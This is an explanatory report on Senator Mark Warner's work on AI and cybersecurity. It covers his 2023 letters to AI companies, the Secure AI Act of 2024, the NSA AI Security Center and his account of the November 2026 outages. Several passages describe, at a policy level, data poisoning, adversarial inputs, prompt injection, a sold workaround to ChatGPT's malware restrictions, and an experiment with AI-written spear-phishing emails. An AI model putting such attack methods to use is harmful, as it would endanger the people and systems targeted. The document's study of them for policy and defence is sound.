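# Mark Warner on artificial intelligence and cybersecurity

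## Warner's cybersecurity record and the agencies he relies on

Mark Warner is a Democratic senator from Virginia, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and a co-chair of the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus. He worked on cybersecurity long before the current AI boom. Since 2023 he has extended that work to artificial intelligence through letters to the chief executives of AI companies, a 2024 bill on reporting flaws in AI systems, and 2026 bills that would require testing before release. Many of the mechanisms in those proposals come from older cybersecurity law and a few federal agencies, so his record before AI explains much of what he now asks for.

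### Career and offices

Warner is a lawyer by training who made his money in mobile phones. He entered the industry in the early 1980s, while the Federal Communications Commission was still working out how to license it, and began by brokering deals for license applicants and carriers, according to the Wireless History Foundation. In 1989 he founded Columbia Capital, a venture capital firm that bought and sold ownership of cellular markets. He later co-founded FleetCall, which became the wireless carrier Nextel. He was more a dealmaker and investor than an engineer, though his press releases call him a "former technology executive." Perhaps that is why his earlier cybersecurity bills relied on purchasing and disclosure and left the technical standards to specialists.

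Warner was governor of Virginia from 2002 to 2006 and won his Senate seat in November 2008. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) lists him on the Finance, Banking, Budget and Rules committees as well as Intelligence, which he joined in 2012. He became Intelligence's vice chairman, a post that goes to the minority party, in January 2017. He became chairman in February 2021, according to WSLS's *Mark Warner named chair of Senate Intelligence Committee* (2021). He returned to the vice chairmanship in January 2025, when Republicans regained the majority.

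The Senate Intelligence Committee oversees the country's spy agencies. Every senator can read classified assessments, but generally only committee members see the sources, methods, programs and budgets behind them, according to *Sen. Warner to Serve as Intel Committee Vice Chairman* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2016). So when Warner warns about foreign hackers, he may be drawing on evidence he cannot publish, which gives his warnings some weight but also means outsiders cannot check them.

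Warner won a fourth term on November 3, 2026, beating the Republican Bert Mizusawa, a retired Army major general, by 60.12% to 39.62% in the unofficial count (Potomac Local News, *Mark Warner wins fourth Senate term, defeating Bert Mizusawa*, 2026). He has said that this campaign was his last. Democrats also took the Senate, 56 seats to 44. Warner will remain vice chair of the Democratic conference, the organization of the party's senators, in the Congress that opens in January 2027 (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026). He has held that post since 2017 (Stanton, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*, 2026).

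Warner's chairmanship of the Intelligence Committee is less settled. *Both Virginia senators likely to be chairmen of important committees* (Pope, 2026) described him on November 19 as "in line" for the post, and the December 3 leadership announcement covers only party posts. As chairman, he would decide what the committee investigates and which bills it takes up, which would help him advance his pending bills. They could still fail, because most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster and President Trump could veto any that passed.

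### The Senate Cybersecurity Caucus

Warner also has a platform in the Senate Cybersecurity Caucus, which he and Cory Gardner, a Colorado Republican, launched on June 14, 2016. Warner said in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Sens. Warner, Gardner Announce Launch of Bipartisan 'Senate Cybersecurity Caucus'* (2016) that nine Senate committees had already held hearings on cybersecurity in that Congress. Each committee had looked at its own part of the subject, such as taxpayer data, deterrent technology or infrastructure, but nobody was looking at the whole. The caucus was meant to bring together senators and staff from different committees and keep them up to date.

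The Senate Cybersecurity Caucus has no formal power. Unlike a committee, it cannot amend a bill or send one to the full Senate. The Senate does not register such groups and has never written separate rules for them, according to Eckman (2023). *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups*, Eckman's report, counted 75 informal groups in the Senate in 2021–2022 and noted some observers' complaint that caucuses have multiplied until few of them matter. Christian Beckner, a former Senate staffer, said in CyberScoop's *Senate Cybersecurity Caucus hopes to unite committees to pass laws* that a caucus's influence depends on how much effort its founders put into it, and that it tends to do better when one of them knows the subject. Spokespeople for the two founders said at the time that they had no specific agenda for the caucus.

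The Senate Cybersecurity Caucus's visible work has been education. In December 2019, for example, the co-chairs arranged a classified briefing for senators on ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The caucus had 17 members that month, according to Nextgov's *Hassan Joins Senate Cybersecurity Caucus* (2019). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, replaced Gardner as co-chair in 2021. Tillis did not run again in 2026, so Warner will need a new Republican co-chair in January.

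The caucus's clearest contribution to legislation is the partnership between its co-chairs. Gardner was Warner's Senate partner on the 2020 device-security law, and Tillis co-sponsored the 2024 AI bill.

### Device standards and breach reports

The device-security law is the *Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020*. The "internet of things" means everyday objects that connect to the internet, such as cameras, thermostats and sensors. Many were sold with fixed passwords and no way to receive a patch, a software change that removes a vulnerability (a weakness an attacker could exploit). Warner and Gardner introduced their first version in 2017. They proposed that the federal government refuse to buy insecure devices, rather than regulate manufacturers directly. They reasoned that the government is such a large customer that the wider market would follow. The Benton Institute's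 *Senate Approves Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act* (2020) repeats this rationale.

The law gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) until March 4, 2021 to publish guidelines for the connected devices that federal agencies own or control. The White House budget office then had six months to review agencies' security policies against those guidelines, according to Kelley Drye's *President Signs IoT Cybersecurity Act of 2020*. The law also called for guidelines on how agencies and their contractors should report vulnerabilities and fixes. From December 2022, an agency could not buy or use a device that its chief information officer found would prevent the agency from following the guidelines, although the law allows waivers for purposes such as national security and research.

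The bill that became law was the House version, from Representatives Robin Kelly and Will Hurd. Warner helped with the early drafting and with getting the bill through the Senate, which passed it by unanimous consent on November 17, 2020. Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs IoT Cybersecurity Measure into Law* (2020) quotes Kelly saying the law "would not have been possible" without Warner and Gardner. The law binds agencies, so a manufacturer that never sells to the government has no obligations under it. Its effect on devices sold to other buyers depends on the market following the government's lead, a hoped-for result that the law does not require.

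The SolarWinds breach became public nine days after the president signed the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act. Attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds's network-management program. About 18,000 customers received the code, and the attackers used it to get inside nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The government learned of this because FireEye, a private security firm, found the intruders in its own network and disclosed the breach, which no general federal law required it to do.

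Warner, who had just become chairman, held a hearing on the breach in February 2021 and concluded that the country could not keep relying on voluntary reporting. In July he introduced the Cyber Incident Notification Act with the Republicans Marco Rubio and Susan Collins. It would have required federal agencies, government contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to report a confirmed intrusion within 24 hours. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water, banking and communications, whose failure would seriously harm the country. The bill would have given legal protection to companies that reported and allowed fines of up to 0.5% of a company's annual revenue for each day it delayed.

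Congress eventually passed a milder law than Warner had proposed. Gary Peters and Rob Portman, the leaders of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, had a competing bill with a longer deadline, and Warner and Collins joined them that autumn in a compromise. It did not make it into the annual defense bill but became the model for the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of March 2022. That law requires critical infrastructure companies to report a substantial incident within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. It relies on subpoenas instead of the daily fines Warner wanted. Companies don't have to report until the responsible agency issues a detailed regulation, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so.

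Warner made the case early with a stricter draft, then accepted a compromise. The final text followed the committee with jurisdiction, although he had founded the caucus to work around such jurisdictional boundaries.

### NIST, CISA and the NSA

Three agencies recur in everything Warner has proposed since, and they have very different powers.

NIST is part of the Commerce Department. Its scientists and engineers write measurement standards and technical guidelines, including widely used ones for cybersecurity and managing AI risks. Federal agencies often have to follow them, but they are mostly voluntary for private companies, and NIST cannot fine anyone.

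The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal agencies' networks, warns the public about attacks in progress and advises the companies that run critical infrastructure. For most of the time since Congress created it in 2018, CISA has depended on those companies' cooperation, although the 2022 reporting law is an exception.

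The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. This work gives it a view of foreign hackers' activity that the other two agencies lack, and its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center shares some of what it learns with private companies. Since 2023 it has also had an AI Security Center. The drawback is that the agency's secrecy may leave companies and researchers unable to examine the basis for its advice.

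### From flaw to patch

Two of these agencies keep the public records of software flaws that Warner later wanted to extend to AI. CISA sponsors the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which describes the flaws.

Log4j is a free component that Java programs use to log their activity. Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, discovered that an attacker could make a program fetch and run code from a computer of the attacker's choosing by getting Log4j to record text of a certain form. Typing the text into a login box could be enough. On November 24, 2021, Alibaba reported this privately to the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that maintains Log4j. Private disclosure is the usual practice because it gives maintainers time to write a patch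 before attackers learn about the flaw.

The CVE program authorizes many software makers, including Apache, to number flaws in their own products. This flaw became CVE-2021-44228. The number lets a bank, a hospital and a maker of security software be certain they are talking about the same flaw, though it contains no technical information beyond the year.

News of the Log4j flaw got out early, and attackers were already exploiting it when Apache published the CVE record and a patched version around December 10. The NVD then imported the record, and NIST's analysts added the details defenders need to act on it: the affected versions, the type of weakness and a severity score, which was the maximum of 10. Security tools read such entries automatically and flag machines that run the affected software. The patch was incomplete, so a second identifier and another patch followed within days. Thousands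 of organizations then had to find and update their own copies of Log4j to be protected.

Funding is one of the system's weak points. Early in 2024, NIST told users to expect backlogs at the NVD. Warminsky reported in *It's time to rethink the national vulnerabilities database for the AI era* that a spokesperson for Warner said the senator supported full funding for NIST. In April 2025, the contract that keeps the CVE program running came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it.

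Flaws in AI models can also differ from those in conventional software. The Log4j flaw was in identifiable code, in numbered versions, that Apache could rewrite. A flaw in an AI model may come from what the model learned from its data, with no faulty line to rewrite. Attacks on AI systems often do not resemble conventional exploits, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024), and Warner's 2024 bill is based on that difference.

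### Target, weapon and defense

"AI and cybersecurity" covers three questions that are easy to run together, and each calls for a different remedy.

One problem is how to protect AI systems from attack. Suppose a bank trains a model to spot fraud, and a thief slips false examples into the training data so that the model learns to overlook one kind of theft. In this attack, called data poisoning, the AI is the target and the bank is a victim.

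Attackers can also use AI as a tool. For example, a criminal could ask a chatbot for a hundred convincing emails from "the payroll department." The emails would harm the people who open them without damaging the chatbot, and securing the model's training data would not protect those people.

AI could also help defenders. A software company might have a model read its code, find a flaw like the one in Log4j, and patch it before release. The worry here is that defenders will use AI too little, because rules that keep a capable model away from criminals may also keep it from this company.

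In April 2023, Warner wrote to AI companies about attacks on AI models and the use of AI in attacks. He raised data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err, as well as the use of AI to write malware and phishing messages (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Prioritize Security and Prevent Malicious Misuse*, 2023). He did not discuss AI as a tool for defenders.

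AI security means protecting an AI system from people who want to steal, manipulate or disable it, while AI safety means preventing its operation from endangering life, health, property or the environment, whether or not anyone attacks it. A spy who copies a company's model without harming anyone has caused only a security failure. If a hospital's model recommends a dangerous dose because its training data were poor, that is a safety failure. It is also a security failure if someone poisoned the data on purpose, and an investigator might not know for months whether that happened. Despite its title, Warner's 2024 proposal, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, calls for reports of both kinds of failure.

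## Protecting AI systems, from the 2023 letters to the Secure AI Act of 2024

### The April 2023 letters

On April 26, 2023, Warner wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Stability AI, Midjourney, Scale AI and Percipient.ai. He urged them to put security first and told them that "some level of regulation is necessary in this field."

Warner worried mainly that AI has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. A company may not know where its training data came from or whether it is accurate, which he called a data supply chain risk. An attacker may poison the data, or fool a finished model with an adversarial example, an input designed to make it err, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to see. Warner (2023) argued that the harm grows when companies build a model into larger systems without working out what depends on it.

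He was also concerned about people misusing models to write malware, phishing messages and disinformation, with the models working as intended. His footnotes on attacks against models cite a security guide and academic papers, while those on misuse cite mostly news stories, including one about hackers selling a way around ChatGPT's restrictions on malware.

Warner put 16 questions to each company. Grouped by subject, they were:

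- Strategy and standards (questions 1, 12, 13 and 14): the company's approach to security, the standards it follows, its part in writing new ones, and how it keeps up with good practice. He asked specifically about NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.
- Access and testing (2, 3 and 8): limits on outsiders' access to the model, monitoring for forbidden uses, independent testing, and protection against unauthorized access.
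- Data and documentation (4, 5 and 10): whether training data are secure and accurate, what the company tells customers about its data and models, and how it protects personal information.
- Attacks and breaches (6, 7, 9 and 11): defenses against prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), detection of breaches, plans for responding to them and warning customers, and past incidents.
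- Wider concerns (15 and 16): bias, trustworthiness and misuse, and any security problems unique to AI that policymakers should address.

Warner asked for answers by May 26, but the companies had no legal duty to reply. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company would respond in "due course," according to CyberScoop's *Sen. Warner: AI firms should put security at the center of their work*. Neither Warner nor the companies appear to have published any replies, so the April letters added little to public knowledge of how the companies protected their models. After a later set of letters, about AI and the 2024 election, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2024) posted replies from 20 companies and named four that had sent none.

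### Less capable and open models

On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies on safety, security and trust. Warner welcomed the commitments the same day but said "we need more than industry commitments" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action*, 2023).

Three days later, in a letter to President Biden, Warner (2023) objected that the commitments applied mostly to the companies' most advanced products. He wrote that less capable models can also be misused and attacked, and that this can happen most often with them because more people use them. He offered no figures, but the argument is plausible, since a scammer does not need the best model to write a convincing email. He wanted similar commitments for open models, which anyone can download. Checks before release matter more for those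 models because the developer cannot recall the copies. Warner also asked for monitoring after release, which would work much better for models that companies run themselves, because a developer cannot watch what people do with a model on their own computers.

The letter is also the clearest origin of Warner's later work on reporting. He told Biden that AI companies had "confided that they would not know how best to report malicious activity." Their examples included suspected break-ins to their networks and foreign hackers using their tools to write malware. CISA, the FBI and the intelligence agencies already had staff for such reports, but Warner thought the agencies had not done enough to reach the AI industry.

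On August 16, Warner wrote to 13 companies, according to *Warner Calls on AI Companies to Ramp Up Safety & Security Measures* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2023). He asked the seven that had made the commitments (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to extend them to their less capable models. He also asked them for new commitments to prevent sexual images made without consent, social scoring, real-time facial recognition, and help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical agents. He asked the other six (Apple, Databricks, Midjourney, Mistral AI, Scale AI and Stability AI) five questions, chiefly whether they already followed the commitments and whether they would sign up to them (Warner, 2023).

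Warner later described his April letters somewhat generously. He told Biden, and then the companies, that he had asked for more money and staff for internal security, but the letters asked questions about security and did not make that request.

### What the Secure AI Act would have done

Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), S. 4230, on May 1, 2024. The bill distinguishes AI security incidents from AI safety incidents. A security incident increases the risk that outsiders can extract information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or manipulate the system "to subvert the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that system or an adjacent one. A safety incident increases the risk that operating the system will cause physical or psychological harm, or endanger human life, health, property or the environment.

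Under both definitions, an event counts if it raises a risk, even when no harm follows. The bill therefore covers near misses, a term that appears in the senators' press release but not in the bill. The definitions are very broad. Under a literal reading, a researcher who publishes a new way to trick a chatbot causes a security incident, because more people can then manipulate the chatbot.

The bill gave NIST and CISA 180 days to start updating the NVD and the CVE program so that they cover AI vulnerabilities "to the greatest extent practicable." Each agency also had to identify the AI flaws its system could not handle and develop another process for them. The bill also required NIST to check whether existing voluntary standards for reporting vulnerabilities work for AI.

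The Secure AI Act would have required NIST and CISA to set up a public database of AI security and safety incidents within a year. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could voluntarily report confirmed or suspected incidents in confidence. NIST would decide which reports described a material risk, giving priority to critical infrastructure, severe consequences and widely used systems. It would give each incident a single identifier, distinguish security incidents from safety incidents, and remove the names of those affected unless they agreed to publication. NIST could also add incidents from public reports.

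CISA would bring together industry and other interested parties to develop best practices for supply chains. The bill would require them to consider risks such as reliance on remote and foreign workers to label data, poor records of where data came from, and attacks on sites that host large open datasets.

The NSA would set up an AI Security Center to provide guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence," which means techniques for subverting an AI system by extracting information about it or learning how to manipulate it. The center would also promote secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industry, and offer researchers a subsidized test-bed where they could study companies' private models with the companies' consent.

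| What Warner raised in 2023 | What the 2024 bill offered |
|---|---|
| Data supply chains | Best practices, led by CISA |
| Data poisoning | Coverage in the NVD and CVE program |
| Adversarial examples | The same coverage, under the name "evasion attacks," plus NSA guidance |
| Leaks of training data | The same coverage, under the name "privacy-based attacks" |
| Independent testing | An NSA test-bed for models whose makers consent |
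| Past security incidents | A public database of voluntary reports |
| Less capable and open models | Definitions that apply to AI of any capability |
| Documentation for customers | Best practices on recording data sources, with no duty to tell customers |
| Misuse for malware, phishing or disinformation | No provision of its own |
| Bias | Nothing |
| Sexual images, social scoring and facial recognition | Nothing specific |

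The bill's largest omission is misuse. A report of criminals using a chatbot to write malware might qualify as a safety incident, since malware endangers property, but no provision is meant to prevent such misuse. Warner's committee addressed misuse in its annual intelligence bill. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (2024) would have required the president to create procedures for AI companies, their customers and researchers to alert the government to AI-written malware, compromised AI systems, biological risks and foreign influence campaigns. The companies had told Warner they lacked procedures much like these.

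The Secure AI Act also contains none of the regulation that Warner had called necessary a year earlier, and it assigns duties only to federal agencies. It authorizes no new money for those duties, despite the NVD's backlogs. In Warner's press release, IBM's vice president for government affairs endorsed the bill but urged Congress to fund the tracking systems adequately.

### Can anyone catalog and patch a model's flaws?

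The case for the bill is that AI flaws differ from software flaws, so existing databases miss them, and that shared reports would keep the same failures from happening again. *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a summary of the bill (Warner and Tillis, 2024), cites NIST's work to support the claim that the flaws differ. AI systems are harder to see into than other software, their failures are harder to reproduce and predict, and methods for testing them are less mature.

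Independent experts broadly agreed. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reported on a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. They found that AI flaws are hard to predict because they usually come from how the training data and the training method interact. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. For example, someone whose sunglasses confuse a facial recognition system may be attacking it or may only be shielding their eyes from the sun.

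The claim that existing databases miss such flaws is only partly right. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that the NVD and the CVE program suit static errors in code but lack support for flaws that come from data, and it proposes a separate database for AI. But *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that ordinary coding errors in machine-learning software already received CVE identifiers. The CVE program's rules also had no strict definition of a vulnerability, and the program had to accept anything that a product's owner considered one. So the rules left room for flaws in models before Warner wrote his bill, and the larger obstacle may have been that few people reported them.

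The old system can handle some flaws in AI software. In 2018, TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, had a buffer overflow, an error in which a program writes more data to a piece of memory than the memory can hold. As with Log4j, a programmer can fix the code, and users can remove the flaw by upgrading to the new version.

The bank whose fraud model learned from poisoned data has to notice the problem, then work out which of its records the thief planted. Deleting them is not enough, because the model has already learned from them, so the bank would have to retrain it. Musser and colleagues warned that retraining can be expensive, can make the model worse at its normal work and is sometimes not feasible. Another bank that trained its own model on its own records has nothing to patch. It might learn from a report what to look for, but that would help much less than a fix.

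A poisoned public dataset fits the old system better. If a hundred companies trained on the same version, an identifier for that version would alert them all to check their models. The CVE program already assigns a single identifier when a flaw in a shared communications protocol makes it unsafe for any product to use. Spring and colleagues explained that this also makes clear that the protocol's designers must fix the problem. The dataset's identifier, though, would not show which of the hundred models had learned the bad behavior.

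Cataloging a model's weakness therefore looks feasible in many cases, but patching it is often not. Developers may have to settle for a mitigation, such as filtering what users type, which makes the flaw harder to exploit but does not remove it. Musser and colleagues expected that some would knowingly keep vulnerable systems online. If no patch is coming, a detailed entry in a public database could help attackers for as long as the model is in use. The bill would require agencies to find the flaws that do not fit existing processes and develop another process for them, which gives the agencies room to address this problem but leaves the solution to them.

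### Voluntary reports and the aviation comparison

Shared reports can prevent repeat incidents only if people submit them. Two public collections of AI failures held 905 and 657 incidents on May 5, 2024, four days after Warner introduced his bill, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). Anyone could submit to either, but neither offered an incentive to do so. Such collections are good at recording failures that the public sees, such as a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet, but a company that catches poisoned data before release has little reason to report it.

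The record for security flaws is thinner. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports 40 vulnerabilities in the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, with 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023. The CVE program assigned identifiers to 1,500 vulnerabilities in its first year, 1999, although many had been discovered earlier. A government database would have more prestige than a volunteer one and would probably receive more reports. But companies would still worry about exposing trade secrets and users' data, two of the obstacles that *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records from a workshop on sharing incidents. Warner's bill offered companies confidentiality, but no reward for reporting and no protection from lawsuits.

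Warner and Tillis used aviation as their model, writing that incident reporting had helped "create and deepen safety cultures" there. Aviation's system protects people who report. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can report it in confidence to NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that some aviation reporting also carries limited immunity from enforcement. NASA cannot take away a pilot's license, and NIST, which cannot fine anyone, would be in a similar position.

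Other parts of aviation's system are missing from the bill. Specialist investigators examine aviation accidents and publish their findings. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases have no such investigators and cover many unrelated industries. Two airlines that fly the same aircraft can use the same lesson, but a hospital's dosing model and a bank's fraud model have much less in common. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

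Aviation reporting is also partly mandatory. European Union rules combine mandatory and voluntary reports, don't punish people who report, and remove identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends considering this arrangement for AI. The aviation comparison is a good argument for confidential reports to an agency that doesn't punish, but a weaker one for a database with no duty to report.

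Warner had reason to know this, because after SolarWinds he had proposed pairing a duty to report breaches with legal protection. He may have chosen a voluntary approach for AI because it was easier to agree on. The approach drew support from a Republican co-sponsor, IBM, the technology trade group ITI and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. In 2026 he turned to compulsory testing.

### What became law

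The Senate referred S. 4230 to its Commerce Committee, on which Warner did not sit, and the bill died there when that Congress ended. Representatives Deborah Ross of North Carolina and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, had introduced a companion bill in the House in September 2024. It had the same four main elements as the Senate bill, according to Ross's office, and did not become law either.

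Only the AI Security Center became law, because Warner could also advance it through the Intelligence Committee, which he then chaired. The committee put the center into its annual bill in June 2024. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024) kept the researchers' test-bed, access to private models and coordination with NIST's AI Safety Institute. Congress removed all three before passing the final text in December 2024 as part of the annual defense bill. The enacted version, U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, keeps the definition of counter-AI word for word, along with the guidance and the promotion of secure use. It adds that the NSA cannot close the center for three years and must give the congressional intelligence committees its reasons six months before closing it.

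The NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, announced the center on September 28, 2023, seven months before Warner introduced his bill, according to Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Federal News Network's *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024) reports that the center had published guidance on deploying AI systems securely by the time Congress acted. Section 6504 therefore gave an existing office a firmer legal basis. The test-bed would have added more, and Musser and colleagues had recommended that governments provide test-beds or enable audits instead of only writing standards.

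Congress also dropped the procedures for companies to report AI threats to the government. In *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), Warner said that the Intelligence Committee had passed bills requiring a strategy of this kind two years in a row, and that President Trump's allies in Congress, whom Warner did not name, had killed the provisions both times.

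U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) expanded the center's mandate in December 2025 to include guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile governments. It allows the NSA to work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and to provide them with computing resources, which could restore a little of the test-bed. The NSA must publish the guidance but may do so in classified form, so some companies that need it might not be able to read all of it.

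## AI as a tool for attackers and defenders

Warner set out his views on AI as a tool for both hackers and defenders in a Senate speech on July 21, 2026. In the same speech, he announced bills on testing AI models before release. In November, he used the same ideas to explain a series of outages at banks, technology companies and federal agencies.

### Warner's claims about attack and defense

Warner told the Senate that the most advanced models can help people identify vulnerabilities, "automate sophisticated cyber operations" and lower the barriers to developing dangerous capabilities (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda*, 2026). He said China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and sophisticated criminal groups were looking for ways to exploit AI for espionage, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and theft of intellectual property. He also warned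 that AI makes it "easier than ever to generate convincing fraud."

Finding flaws faster gives a skilled hacker more ways into a well-defended network, and automation lets the same hacker attack more targets at once. Lower barriers matter most for people who could not have attacked anyone before. Warner did not say which of these worried him most, and he gave no figures or examples for any of them.

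On defense, he said AI would strengthen the country's ability to "detect cyber intrusions, identify emerging threats" and help analysts process information at a scale no human workforce could. For example, a large company's network may record millions of events a day, and a model could pick out the few that suggest an intruder. His 2023 letters did not mention defensive uses. In July he still listed AI's ability to find vulnerabilities only as a danger, although defenders can use it too.

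Warner has said little about phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open malicious files. He raised it in his April 2023 letters, but in July he came no closer to it than the remark about fraud. He had a natural opportunity to discuss it on February 23, 2026, when he spoke at the opening of an Arlington, Virginia, office for KnowBe4, a security company best known for training employees to recognize phishing. *Sen. Warner seeks national edge on AI* (Egitto, 2026) led with his views on jobs and competition with China.

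His concern about fraud is still plausible. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 101 volunteers in four groups were sent emails. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click the link. Human experts who tailored emails to each person got 54% to click, as did an AI system that researched its targets and wrote to them without human help. With some human help, the AI system reached 56%.

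The gap between 12% and 54% mostly shows the value of tailoring a message, since human experts achieved it too. AI did the experts' work at much lower cost, which would let a criminal send tailored messages to far more people. The groups were small, and someone who clicks a link may still not hand over money. The models also date from 2024, so the study probably understates what current ones can do.

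Warner also did not mention in the July speech Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic restricted in April because of its hacking ability, or the cuts at CISA, the agency that would carry out much of what he has proposed. Both are directly relevant to his argument about the November outages.

### The November 2026 outages

On November 17, after a week of failures, Warner said there was no indication of a cyberattack, foreign interference or a coordinated effort. His explanation, quoted in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026), was that AI was finding vulnerabilities so quickly and in so many systems that companies and agencies felt they had to install many patches at once, which strained systems that "weren't built to handle that pace of change."

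Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. AI finds flaws faster than people could.
2. Attackers can therefore use those flaws sooner.
3. Organizations have to patch in haste.
4. Hasty changes break systems, especially old ones.

Warner only implied the second step, but the third depends on it, because nobody needs to hurry if attackers are slow.

The fourth step is the easiest to believe. A patch changes software that other software relies on, so a careful bank first tests it on a copy of its systems and then installs it in stages. A bank that skips those precautions may discover a conflict only when customers cannot log in. In July 2024, before AI was finding many flaws, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

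Warner called his assessment preliminary and, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026), did not name the affected systems or give technical findings. On November 19 he told a Richmond television station that there was "no evidence this is an AI-generated attack," as quoted in the headline of Thompson's *Warner on recent tech outages* (2026). He did, however, blame AI for the pressure on defenders.

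The affected organizations gave various causes. The table draws on Gatz's *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* (2026) and ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). Its last column compares each public explanation with Warner's.

| Organization and date | What failed | Cause given | Fit with hasty patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, November 10 | iCloud mail, photos and sign-in | None | Unknown |
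| Microsoft, November 12 | Outlook, Teams and other services, for more than a day | A months-old server bug exposed by routine network changes | Poor |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), November 13 | Flight departures nationwide, for almost five hours | A flood of data on an old network during an equipment upgrade | Poor |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | Logins and payments | A software bug | Possible |
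| United Airlines, November 16 | Apps that pilots use | A "technology issue" | Unknown |
| Apple, November 17 | Apple Pay, the App Store and iCloud | An internal update | Possible |
| Marriott, November 17 | Sign-in on its website and app | A technical issue | Unknown |
| National Security Agency (NSA), November 17 | Part of its classified internal network | Scheduled maintenance | Good, given later evidence |

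The FAA's ground stop was the most serious failure, and it does not fit Warner's account well. A contractor was replacing copper lines with fiber-optic ones and had installed a new router in Arkansas. A flood of data destabilized radar and radio feeds at 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centers. This is good evidence that changing an old system can break it, but nobody has said the work was a response to a vulnerability, found by AI or otherwise. The FAA was still investigating the root cause, while Microsoft told reporters that its own problem was "not related to cyber or AI."

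The NSA's outage is the best evidence for Warner's argument. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton linked the outage to patching of PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. Researchers had used AI to find two critical PHP flaws the month before. If the NSA was patching those flaws, nearly every step from their discovery to the outage is accounted for. It is least clear that the NSA acted in haste, since PHP's maintainers had released the fixes almost four weeks earlier and the NSA described its work as "scheduled routine maintenance."

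JPMorgan's outage is harder to judge because a patch can introduce a bug. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) summarizes a Washington Sun report that sources from Wall Street and the NSA had told Congress that updates meant to protect against AI-assisted attacks were triggering outages. A congressional official told the Sun that organizations were installing more patches at once than "the system was designed for." Warner may have heard the same briefings, since his wording is similar. If so, his explanation is based on more than the companies have published, but the public cannot check it.

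Clayton's position was close to Warner's, though he stated it differently on consecutive days. On November 17 he told Fox Business that institutions were patching on a much larger scale because people had identified so many vulnerabilities, and that their systems were "not coming back as expected in all cases." The next day he told a House committee that these were separate outages associated with maintenance and technical changes. Both statements can be true, because many organizations may be patching faster for the same reason and each may still fail because of its own mistake.

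Outside experts were divided. Arun Sundararajan of New York University told reporters that finding vulnerabilities had become dramatically easier but fixing them had not sped up equally, which supports the general argument. His colleague Vasant Dhar said that "no one has fully explained anything," according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

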